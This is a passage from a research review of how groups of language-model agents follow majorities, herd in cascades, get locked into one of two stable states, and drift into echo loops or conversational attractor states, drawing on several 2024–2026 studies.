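To test for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 ordinary agents. They varied the number of fixed agents as the external condition, much as an ant experiment could vary colony size. They started with 30 agents fixed on option B, gradually removed them, and then added agents fixed on option A until there were 30. They then ran the whole sequence in reverse.

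For the gender pair with Gemma 3 27B, the ordinary agents switched sides abruptly, but at a different number of fixed agents when that number was rising than when it was falling. Between those two points, the majority could favor either option, depending on the direction of the sweep. Ant researchers have rarely varied a condition in both directions like this.

A loop can also appear because a group responds slowly, so the length of each stage of the sweep matters. After each change in the number of fixed agents, De Marzo and colleagues gave the group 50 steps to adjust and then averaged its state over the next 25. They define a time step as one agent's update. If "step" has that meaning here, agents answered about once on average during the adjustment period, and about 36% did not answer at all.

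That would not be enough. A group of agents with no bias and β = 0.9 has only one stable state. Without any fixed agents, a small majority in this group shrinks by only about 10% per round, so about 86% of it would remain after 75 single updates, or one and a half rounds. The group would lag behind the changing conditions and trace a loop without being bistable. If a step instead means a full round of 50 updates, less than 1% of the majority would remain after the adjustment period, and the sweep was slow enough.

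Averaged across models and option pairs, groups switched about where the equations predict. This is some evidence that the sweep was slow enough, since a sweep that was too fast should make groups switch later. The agreement could be partly luck, because chance can push a group of 50 over its tipping point early and hide a delay. Repeating the sweep at half the speed would show whether lag or bistability caused the loop, because a loop caused by lag would get narrower, while one caused by bistability would keep most of its width.

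The runs without fixed agents are stronger evidence of bistability. With the gender pair, groups that started with 90% of their agents on the less favoured option moved further toward it and ended nearly unanimous. A group slowly returning to a single stable state would have moved back toward the favoured option.

In another test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 fixed agents to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back when they removed the fixed agents. With the renewable energy pair, however, a group returned to its original side after the fixed agents were removed, even though there had been 225 of them. Both results match the boundary's prediction.

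The length of a run matters most for pairs of β and h close to the boundary. With β = 2 and h = 0.3, just outside it, the average equation takes about ten rounds to bring a group from 95% on the less favoured side back to an even split. With h = 0.2, just inside, a group of 50 also returns eventually, after about 150 rounds on average if each answer is treated as a separate chance event. An experimenter would need runs much longer than ten rounds and much shorter than 150 to tell these two cases apart. The average time to return rises steeply with group size, reaching tens of thousands of rounds for 200 agents with the same β and h.

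Together, the experiments provide good evidence that some groups of agents are bistable, and this evidence does not depend on the hysteresis loop. The exact width of the loop and the classification of pairs near the boundary are less certain.

### What the percentages depend on

For some models, about 60% of pairs fall inside the boundary. This share does not estimate how often agents get stuck in practice, because De Marzo and colleagues selected the pairs by hand and repeated some issues. Abortion and gun control each appear in three wordings.

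The results also depend somewhat on the prompt. In tests on three models with five introductions to the list, the response was always S-shaped, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In all five versions the agent had little information besides the list, so a model might be repeating the option that appears most often in its prompt without treating the list as other agents' judgments. That would still make a group bistable, but the tendency might be much weaker if agents exchange reasons or can check facts.

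In all three small open models that De Nobili (2026) tested in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent's own bias influenced its answer much more than its neighbours did. De Nobili placed the agents on a square grid, where each saw only its four nearest neighbours, and required each to answer "yes" or "no" when asked which state it would like to have. De Nobili then fitted how strongly each model responded to its neighbours and to its own bias.

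The model most responsive to its neighbours was Llama 3.1 8B at a very low sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). De Nobili's estimates for it correspond to a β of about 1.4 and an h of about 2. No majority can cancel a bias greater than 1, because m cannot go below −1. Even when all four neighbours hold the other answer, the formula gives an agent a roughly 94% chance of choosing its favoured one. A grid of such agents will agree almost completely without amplification, and it has no second stable state.

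The choice of words probably explains much of the difference. Language models tend to prefer "yes" to "no" whatever the question, and swapping the two labels between runs, as De Nobili did, could measure this preference but not remove it. The grid may also matter, since four neighbours exert less pressure than a list of 49 agents. De Nobili's result is thus compatible with bistability among agents with a weaker bias, but it is a reason not to infer influence from agreement. If copies of one model agree because they share a bias, their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's answer.

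Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also found that bias matters. Standard models in which each agent moves toward the average opinion of the others failed to track how opinions changed in networks of language models. Simple changes made these standard models substantially more accurate, especially adding a built-in opinion toward which each agent keeps returning.

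De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases across the 100 option pairs. Using different models in one group may therefore not cancel their biases, and the group may have less independent information than the number of models in it suggests.

### A frontier model in a game with payoffs

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and rewarded the agents for their choices. In each run, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15. One reward was highest at position 12 and fell to zero at position 0, which carried a separate bonus. Agents also earned more for matching their neighbours' positions. Qian combined three sizes of reward with three sizes of bonus and ran each combination with the same eight random seeds (starting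 numbers for a program's random choices). There were 72 runs of 18 rounds each.

Qian had pre-registered the test by publishing the predictions and the criteria for judging them before the runs. The main prediction was that the group's average position would change smoothly with the reward and the bonus. This depended on the agents staying spread out along the line, but they gathered together in all 72 runs. The variance of their positions would be 21.25 if they were evenly scattered, and the pre-registered criteria required at least 5.31. The highest variance in any run was 4.85, and the median was zero. The prediction therefore could not be tested, as Qian reports.

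The number of runs, out of eight, in which the group gathered at or very near position 0 was as follows:

| Bonus at position 0 | Highest reward 3 | Highest reward 8.4 | Highest reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Most of this pattern can be explained without amplification, because agents that read the same list of payoffs would gather at the best position even if they ignored one another.

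The runs that ended somewhere else provide better evidence. With a bonus of 6, the agents in two runs all stayed at position 13 throughout the measured rounds. Position 13 paid 7.7, while the adjacent position 12 paid the highest reward, 8.4. An agent that moved alone would have gained 0.7 but lost the bonus for being with its neighbours. This resembles lock-in, but the game itself penalised leaving. The agents that De Marzo and colleagues studied followed majorities without being paid to.

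Qian describes the group as bistable when the two payoffs are close, with the seed deciding the outcome. The three lone runs in the table in which a group settled at position 0, although position 12 had the higher payoff, fit that description. However, all three used the same seed, so they are not independent cases. Their agreement suggests that something set by the seed, perhaps the starting positions, favoured position 0. Chance seems to have mattered as well, because when Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, which should have made position 0 more attractive, the group with that seed went to position 12.

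The study has a single author and used one model in a narrow task, and Qian acknowledges the limits of the model and scale. Its predictions did not include bistability, and it did not test hysteresis, because no run raised a payoff and then lowered it. The study suggests that the tendency to gather is not confined to small models. Qian had made two earlier attempts with a much smaller model, of 1.5 billion parameters. In one, the agents stayed scattered almost at random. In the other, a simpler game with eight positions, any effect of the reward was too small to distinguish from chance.

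### Group size

The first work on β, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), tested whether groups could agree at all. It used nearly the same procedure but named the options with meaningless letters, which were swapped at random during each run so that neither option could benefit from a bias toward its name. Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus still reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The full agreement is a case of symmetry breaking, and majority-following is its only plausible cause here.

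De Marzo and colleagues also found in 2024 that β usually fell as groups grew. They calculated the critical group size above which full agreement becomes very unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Science Advances* has published the study, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

Groups larger than this critical size can still be bistable, because bistability among unbiased agents only requires β to be above 1. When everyone else agrees, an unbiased agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β). At the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues used, β = ½ ln N, a group of N agents therefore has about one dissenter at any moment. For 1,000 agents, this threshold is about 3.5. At β = 3, the group would usually have two or three dissenters and would rarely be unanimous, but its majority would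 be extremely stable.

The 2026 study added a bias term, h, which made it possible to test whether a group could settle against its agents' preference. It also found no general decline in β with group size. For the three models tested in groups of 20 to 500, β tended to stay level or rise slightly as groups grew, while the bias tended to shrink. Both trends would make larger groups at least as likely as smaller ones to be bistable. It is hard to say why the two studies found different trends in β, because they used different models and mostly different kinds of options.

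In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that never see the whole group. In each round, two agents each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 otherwise. An agent remembers only its last five rounds, and the prompt does not tell it that it belongs to a larger group. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups, which let them study thousands of agents. The simulations gave results close to those from actual language-model agents in the cases they compared.

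Using four models and 11 word pairs, Flint and colleagues found that a group's usual choice could exaggerate an agent's initial preference, reverse it or appear when the agent had none. For example, all four models started with nearly identical tendencies between "her" and "his", but groups running on two of the models settled on "her" and groups on the other two settled on "his". The researchers call such mismatches misalignment. As City St George's explains in *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, they mean a gap between individual and group preference, not a departure from human values.

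Small groups could settle on either word, because a few chance matches early on filled most agents' memories. As groups grew, they settled on one of the two words more often. For one pair of words with GPT-4o, the share of runs ending on that word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% over four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

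Flint and colleagues' mean-field analysis indicates that large groups can have two stable states even when they reach the same word every time. According to their stability results, agreement on either word is stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, including all 11 pairs for GPT-4o and for Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, but only two for Llama 3.1 70B. The large groups always reached the same word because all their agents began with empty memories. From that starting point, the average dynamics led to one of the stable states, and chance was too weak in a large group to send it to the other.

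An experimenter who only starts large groups from scratch could therefore miss the other stable state. To find it, they would have to first fill the agents' memories with the less successful word, then watch for many more than five rounds per agent so that those memories had time to disappear.

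## Experiments on herding and cascades among language-model agents

In most of the majority-following experiments, agents had little information except a list of what others supported. When agents can also judge the options themselves, a majority may cause herding, in which choices move away from independent judgment and toward what others chose. Herding can develop through a cascade, a run of choices in which early choices make later agents more likely to choose the same option. Early choices can have this effect for two reasons, and how easily a group recovers from a bad start depends on which reason applies.

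### Inference and popularity

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee described how copying can spread among people who all reason correctly, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper. Suppose diners arrive one at a time at two restaurants, A and B, one of which is better. Each diner has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Diners can see where earlier diners went, but not their hints.

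The first diner follows her hint, so the others can infer it from her choice. If the second diner's hint conflicts with hers, the evidence is evenly balanced, and he follows his own. When the first two both choose A, the third diner knows that both their hints favoured A. Even if her own hint favours B, A is still 70% likely to be better, so she chooses A. Because she would choose A with either hint, the fourth diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did.

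*Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines an informational cascade as occurring when an agent's decision becomes independent of its private signal. In the restaurant example, a cascade starts after 3.4 diners on average, and about 16% of the time it leads to the worse restaurant. A diner who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps each individual. But the group does much worse than it could by pooling all its private signals.

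A thousand diners may follow the first two into A, but the evidence for A still amounts to two hints, which make it 84% likely to be better. *Steering the Herd* (2025) describes this as an absorbing state, in which public belief stops changing because diners' choices no longer reveal their private information. Public information can still change it. A newspaper review that favours B and is 95% accurate would send the next diner to B whatever her hint. If the review were only 70% accurate, diners whose hints favour B would have equal evidence for A and B. They would follow their hints, and choices would reveal information again.

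In cumulative advantage, an option's popularity itself makes people more likely to choose it, perhaps because it is easier to notice. An ant trail works this way, since an ant at a fork responds to the scent without working out what earlier ants knew. The scent left by a thousand crossings attracts it more strongly than the scent left by two, so the same new information has less effect as the trail grows.

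Experiments can help separate the two mechanisms by stating how accurate each piece of information is. In an investment task in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), a language model received a private fact about a startup that pointed to the right category 70% of the time. It then saw the decisions of one to three analysts, each also 70% accurate. If the analysts judged independently, one who disagrees cancels out the private fact, and two who disagree make their answer 70% likely to be right. A model that follows two analysts may therefore be reasoning well, and only a stronger response than these probabilities justify would suggest that popularity itself influences the model. The analysts were not among the experiment's agents, so the task cannot show whether a group would amplify its own early choices.

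*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that a sequence of its agents will herd in finite time. Those agents choose the best action given their beliefs, as the diners do. The theorem therefore describes the result of rational inference, and is weaker evidence about language models that choose without such a rule.

### The Music Lab experiment and its adaptation

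The largest test with real feedback among agents is modelled on Music Lab, an online experiment with human participants that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided the participants among separate copies of the market, called worlds. Participants in the independent world could not see others' choices, while those in the eight influence worlds saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. One version arranged the songs randomly in a grid, and a second listed them in order of downloads.

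Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially in the ordered list. A song that got ahead early by chance could become a hit even if it had done rather poorly in the independent world.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to language-model agents. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent picked four songs by title, read their lyrics instead of hearing the music, and decided whether to recommend each of the four. To vary the agents' tastes, the prompt gave each one an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

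For each of 13 models, the researchers created one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw each song's recommendation count, but the titles were in random order. In the eight strong-influence worlds, the titles were also sorted by count. All counts started at zero and rose with each recommendation. Each agent acted once, exchanged no messages and saw only the counts from its own world. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

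### How far the agents strayed

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influence world departed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ is its share in the independent world. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. It was significantly above zero for every model under both kinds of influence. On average it was about nine times the human value under weak influence and about four times under strong influence, with Music Lab's two versions as the human benchmark.

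D depends partly on how evenly the independent choices are spread, so these ratios do not mean that the agents copied nine or four times as much. A song that rises from 1% to 10% of recommendations adds 0.23 to D, but one that rises from 3% to 10% adds only 0.12. The models' independent choices were more concentrated than people's. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all shares are equal, averaged 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. The models probably left more songs with tiny independent shares, and a cascade that raises the share of one of those songs produces a large D.

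The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence. It does not use the independent shares. Under strong influence, averaged over the 13 models, about 57% of one world's recommendations would have to go to different songs to match another world's, compared with about 7% for two random halves of an independent world. Since the worlds had the same songs, model and method of generating agents, shared preferences cannot explain the difference between them. Early chance differences must have grown, as they do when an ant colony breaks symmetry.

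All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. Sorting the titles by count increased unpredictability in 12 of the 13 models. Most models had little preference for titles near the top of a randomly ordered list, which suggests they responded mainly to the counts. People had a much stronger preference for the top, so the comparison under strong influence may understate how much more the agents responded to popularity itself.

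Hashemi and colleagues also correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. The table gives these correlations for a few populations, along with those between influence worlds and the independent world.

| Population | Influence world and independent world, weak influence | Influence world and independent world, strong influence | First 30 and later agents, strong influence |
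|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.341 | 0.177 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.684 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later choices better than the independent world did for every model. With Gemma 3 4B, later agents almost exactly reproduced the first 30 agents' recommendations. Under weak influence, the first 30 were the better predictor for 12 models but not for people, whose first 30 participants predicted later downloads poorly (0.316).

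Reducing the sampling temperature of the eight non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased their average divergence, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents pick 12 titles to read instead of four reduced average divergence across all models from 1.19 to 0.75, so the choice of what to read was an important part of the feedback that drove the cascades. Popular songs crowded others out before any agent had seen their lyrics.

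The experiment cannot show whether agents treated the counts as evidence of quality or favoured popular songs for their popularity alone. An agent that can read only four lyrics has good reason to use the counts as a guide. Telling some agents that the counts were random could help separate the two explanations. Those agents should stop inferring quality from the counts, but any direct effect of popularity would remain.

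### Whether the cascades corrected themselves

A group self-corrects when its choices move back toward its members' independent judgments. In 2022, Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that songs' popularity matched their independent appeal more closely as downloads accumulated. Hashemi and colleagues applied his method to people and models. They split the choices in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and calculated how well each half's song ranking matched the independent ranking.

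For people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. For the models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A small change is less informative for GPT-5 than for Gemma 3 4B, because the GPT-5 populations strayed less and so had less to correct.

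A run of 720 agents may be too short to settle the matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a fraction w of new recommendations is made in proportion to the songs' popularity so far, and the rest follows independent judgment. For any w below 1, a song's share then approaches, on average, the share it would get from independent judgment alone. The gap shrinks in proportion to t^−(1−w), where t is the number of recommendations. Doubling t shrinks the gap by 29% when w = 0.5 but by only 7% when w = 0.9. In the second case, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many recommendations.

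Such a group has only one stable state and would eventually correct itself, but an experimenter would see almost no movement. If the agents' response to popularity were steeper than proportional, a song's early lead could last indefinitely, as an early lead can on a busy ant trail. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups might correct themselves over a longer sequence. Their results are strong evidence of amplification and of dependence on early choices, but do not show that the groups had more than one stable state.

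The counts also never fell, like a pheromone trail that does not evaporate. An early recommendation stayed in the displayed count for the whole run, even if later agents did not agree with it. Showing only the most recent hundred recommendations would better test whether new recommendations could sustain a song's lead.

People and models also had different tasks. The Music Lab participants listened to songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they wanted, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four and made recommendations to others. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matching experiment with people. Each world used a single model, and a mixture might behave differently, though perhaps not by much if models tend to share biases.

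### Sharing on a network

The agents in the song experiment all saw the same running totals. On a social network, each agent sees only what its own contacts have done, and some agents have many more contacts than others. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied how posts spread among 1,000 agents connected in this way, all using mistral:7b, a small open model.

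At the start of each run, a random fraction of agents had already shared a political post. Each of their contacts then received a prompt with the number of supporters among the accounts it followed, and answered whether it would share the post too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared. The run ended when no new agents shared the post in a round.

Baumann and Starnini also questioned single agents to measure f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares a post when m of them have. They used 200 queries for each combination of m, k and post. The probability depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction who had shared. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the probability was at most 0.01, but when 20 of 100 had, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share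 when about 30% of them had, while for an agent with 152 contacts, about 10% was enough.

Baumann and Starnini consider this consistent with the 2024 finding of De Marzo and colleagues that majority-following weakens in larger groups. But the two results seem to describe different things, since a lower threshold means an agent starts to share at a smaller fraction, while a lower β means its response is less steep.

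Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it with a probability of 0.82. For the other three posts, about migration and the police, the probability was at most 0.23.

Repeated chances make an agent more likely to share by the end of a run than f suggests. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

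F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

If f is 0.1 for one contact, 0.2 for two and 0.4 for three, then F after three contacts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%.

On a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average, the final audience for three of the posts grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers, but the gun post's final audience jumped to about 73% when about 1.6% of agents had shared it at the start. Early in a run, each new sharer of the gun post led an average of 0.79 further agents to share it after seeing only that one contact do so, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. A value above 1 would let even a tiny number of initial sharers reach much of the network. At 0.79, the post still needed some agents to have two or more contacts who shared it.

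All four posts made such jumps both on a network with five contacts per agent and on one where a few agents had very many contacts. On the five-contact network, the initial fraction of agents needed for a post to reach half of them ranged from about 6% to 21%.

These jumps show a threshold but not hysteresis. An agent that had shared stayed a sharer for the rest of the run, so a large audience could not shrink. Testing for hysteresis would require letting agents withdraw a post, then gradually removing the initial sharers to see whether the audience collapsed only when fewer of them remained than had been needed to build it.

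Simulations that replaced each agent with random draws from f(m, k) closely matched the runs with real agents, including the points at which posts took off, and so did a mean-field calculation. This is not very surprising, because an agent with no memory that sees only the post, m and k cannot respond to anything else. The more useful finding is that simpler measurements gave poor predictions. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predicted audience was off by an average of 14% of the network.

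Giving every agent the response of agents with 155 contacts was worse in nearly every case. Every post spread through every network from a tiny start if that response depended on the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared the post, but posts barely spread if it depended on the number who had. A value of β from a group in which every agent sees all the others may therefore predict little about agents on a network.

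The measured curves may not apply to other agents, since they come from one model, one prompt and four posts. The prompt gave each agent the role of a user trying to maximize engagement. Such a user has a reason to share whatever is already popular, so the curves may partly reflect that role.

### Do more capable models herd more or less?

De Marzo and colleagues found in 2024 that the most advanced models they tested followed majorities most closely. The largest group that could reach full agreement grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. In 2026, De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families. The larger model had a higher β for most pairs of options, though the difference was pronounced only in the Qwen2.5 family. They expect that as models become more capable, groups will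 more often get stuck on the option their agents favour less.

Hashemi and colleagues found the opposite trend. Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, diverged less from independent judgment. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability relative to the independent world was about −0.7 under both.

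One likely reason for the conflict is that the models reasoned by different amounts before answering. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in every model for which they list a reasoning setting. In the song experiment, five of the 13 models were reasoning models, run at medium effort where that could be set, and they strayed much less than the others. These five also had much higher index scores, averaging 32 against 11 for the rest, so the overall trend mixes the effects of capability and reasoning.

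DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which ran without reasoning, have similar capability scores (19 and 21). Under strong influence, R1's choices correlated with its independent ones at 0.633 and V3.1's at 0.317. This suggests that reasoning has an effect separate from capability, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, which also differ in other ways. Capability may matter too, since the higher-scoring of the eight non-reasoning models tended to stay closer to their independent choices (a rank correlation of about 0.6 under strong influence), but eight models are too few to rule out chance.

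The tasks also drew on different abilities. In the 2024 study, the options were meaningless letters, so an agent had no judgment of its own to abandon. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that capable models follow majorities more because they process the list of opinions more faithfully. In the song experiment, a capable model could also make better use of the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo that fits this explanation. On questions whose answers a model could work out, reasoning made models better at resisting wrong peers and more receptive to right ones. On two other tests, there was still a trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones.

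Divergence and β could move in opposite directions even on the same task, because divergence also depends on the agents' own preferences. In the β–h model, a group with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 can get stuck on the side its agents favour less, but a group with β = 3 and a bias of 0.5 cannot. The second group follows majorities more strongly and still ends up closer to its own preferences. Reasoning models may resemble the second group, since their independent choices were more concentrated on a few songs than those of other models (an average Gini coefficient of 0.53 against 0.40). If so, they could herd less because they agree more to begin with, without being less responsive to others.

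The two studies' results are consistent for the models they both tested, Gemma 3 12B and 27B without reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues found that the larger model tended to follow majorities more, and in the song experiment its choices also differed more from those it made independently. But the smaller Gemma 3 4B showed the largest difference of the three in the song experiment, so size alone does not explain the pattern.

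An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same models both tasks, with reasoning on and off, and measuring their independent choices and their responses to majorities of different sizes. If reasoning explains the conflict, switching it off should make the capable models herd in the song task. If the task explains it, then with reasoning on or off, capable models should follow majorities more than weaker models do when the options are letters, and less when there are lyrics to read. A third task with known right answers would show whether capable models that resist the majority judge the options better or only have stronger preferences.

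## Echo loops in agent conversations and deployed systems

Each agent in the song experiment acted once, so it never saw its own recommendation again. When agents work together over many turns, one agent's message enters another's context (the text a language model reads before it answers), and the second agent repeats the message in its own words. The first agent then treats the repetition as new support. In this echo loop, agents can become more confident without learning anything new. The loop resembles an ant mill, in which ants follow a trail they keep renewing themselves.

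### One observation counted three times

Suppose three agents are looking for the cause of a website failure, and at first the database and the network are equally likely to be at fault. Agent A finds a log entry that points to the database, and such entries are right 70% of the time. A tells B that the database is probably at fault. B and C have no evidence of their own, but B repeats the claim to A and C, and C repeats it to A.

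If A treats the two messages as separate findings, each 70% accurate, it counts three findings when there is only one. Three independent findings would make the database 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%, likely to be at fault, but the correct figure is still 70%. If the messages circulate again and A counts two more findings, its estimate rises to 99%.

The error matters most when better evidence arrives. Suppose a test that is 90% accurate now points to the network. Combined with the single log entry, this result leaves a 21% chance that the database is at fault. But an agent that has counted the log entry three times puts the chance at 59%, so it keeps working on the database.

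Diners who reason correctly in the restaurant cascade count the queue as only two hints, however long it gets. But in an echo loop, the apparent evidence grows each time the message goes round. If each message cited the log entry it was based on, A could recognise its own observation and count it only once.

If A averaged the three reports instead of adding up their evidence, it would stay at 70%. But averaging can still leave a group stuck if the messages are coarse.

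### A model of messages and echo chambers

Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026), in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, studied groups that must keep track of a changing environment. Their agents are equations, not language models. The environment is in one of two conditions, +1 or −1, and switches between them. In each round, an agent combines its own noisy observation, o, with messages from k neighbours to form an estimate:

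e = (o + ω × sum of the messages) / (1 + kω)

The social weight, ω, measures how heavily the agent counts one message compared with its own observation. Most simulations had 512 agents, each with eight neighbours on average.

When agents send their raw observations or exact estimates, the group always reaches its only stable state, in which the average estimate matches the environment. Exact estimates circulate among the agents, and a high social weight makes the group slow to change. With eight neighbours and ω = 4, the average estimate closes only 1/33 of the gap between it and the environment per round, so halving the gap takes about 23 rounds.

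Now suppose agents can send only +1 or −1, whichever is nearer to their estimate. An agent with an estimate of −0.1 sends the same message as one with an estimate of −1, so its neighbours can't tell that it is less certain. When the environment changes from −1 to +1, all the neighbours are still sending −1, and an agent changes its message only if its own observation is greater than kω.

A simplified calculation shows the effect of the social weight, ω. It assumes that every agent has eight neighbours and fresh noise each round, with a standard deviation of 2.24, the value in Kong and colleagues' mean-field analysis. At ω = 0.5, about 9% of agents switch in the first round. Their messages make it easier for others to switch, and most agents are right by the sixth round. At ω = 1, only about one agent in a thousand switches, too few to influence the rest, and the group stays wrong.

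Kong and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in their simulations. As social weight increased from zero, accuracy first improved because agents' errors partly cancelled out. Beyond a critical weight, accuracy dropped sharply and eventually fell below what agents achieved by ignoring one another. The researchers traced the hysteresis loop by sweeping the environment slowly in both directions, through values beyond +1 and −1. The loop was so wide that after an ordinary change from −1 to +1, the agents stayed in their old state, even though their own observations pointed to the change.

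Messages with three or five levels narrowed the loop. An agent whose estimate is close to zero can then send 0 or −0.5, which passes on some of its doubt. But when agents used only the two strongest messages they received, hysteresis appeared even with exact estimates, because the strongest messages tend to exaggerate the group's average.

The researchers also let agents occasionally find out whether they had acted correctly. An agent that learned it was wrong switched from using its neighbours' messages to ignoring them, or the reverse. A group with ω = 4 escaped lock-in this way, although each agent received feedback only about once in 5,000 rounds. The agents that still used messages became better informed than those that ignored them, because some of their neighbours were judging independently.

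Language-model agents can express doubt in their messages, but in the majority-following experiments they saw only which option each agent supported. The model suggests that adding levels of confidence might narrow the hysteresis loop in such groups. This is only a prediction, since language models may not average what they read.

### Conversations between copies of a model

A conversation has reached a fixed point if it settles into one state and stays there. It is in a cycle if it keeps passing through the same states in the same order. A stable pattern of either kind should return after a small disturbance, so repeated words or actions alone don't show stability.

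In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its system card (a report on a model's testing and behaviour). An attractor is a state or cycle that a process approaches from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, reproduces closing turns that contain little more than thanks, silence and stillness.

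This looks more like a fixed point than a cycle, because the theme stays the same while the messages get shorter. But the frequency of this ending does not show that it is stable. An experimenter could test that by giving the pair a practical task and checking whether they return to this state afterwards.

The cause is also uncertain. Ko and Geiping cite an explanation in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. The interviewer in *Claude Finds God*, a conversation with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, also described the behaviour as a feedback loop. But Claude might drift toward these themes in any long conversation without a task, even if its partner did not encourage them. Two copies share whatever tendencies the model has, so their conversations cannot separate these explanations. Pairing Claude with a scripted partner that stayed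 friendly but never mentioned spiritual themes would help to tell them apart.

Conversation alone does not produce the state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it within the first half of their dialogues and stayed there, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The classification depends on a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned the dialogues to six preset phases and is one of the models that reached the state.

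*Section 5*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports less spiritual behaviour in that model than in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The result comes from an automated audit of behaviour, not from conversations between copies of the model, so it does not show that the end state has disappeared.

Ko and Geiping's own experiment did more to separate the model's effect from that of the interaction. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of one model and then between different models. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, to measure how far apart the responses were. Debates between copies of one model started in a similar region of the space defined by these numbers, then moved to regions characteristic of each model. The pattern persisted when they replaced the opposing roles with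 neutral ones, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three seeds.

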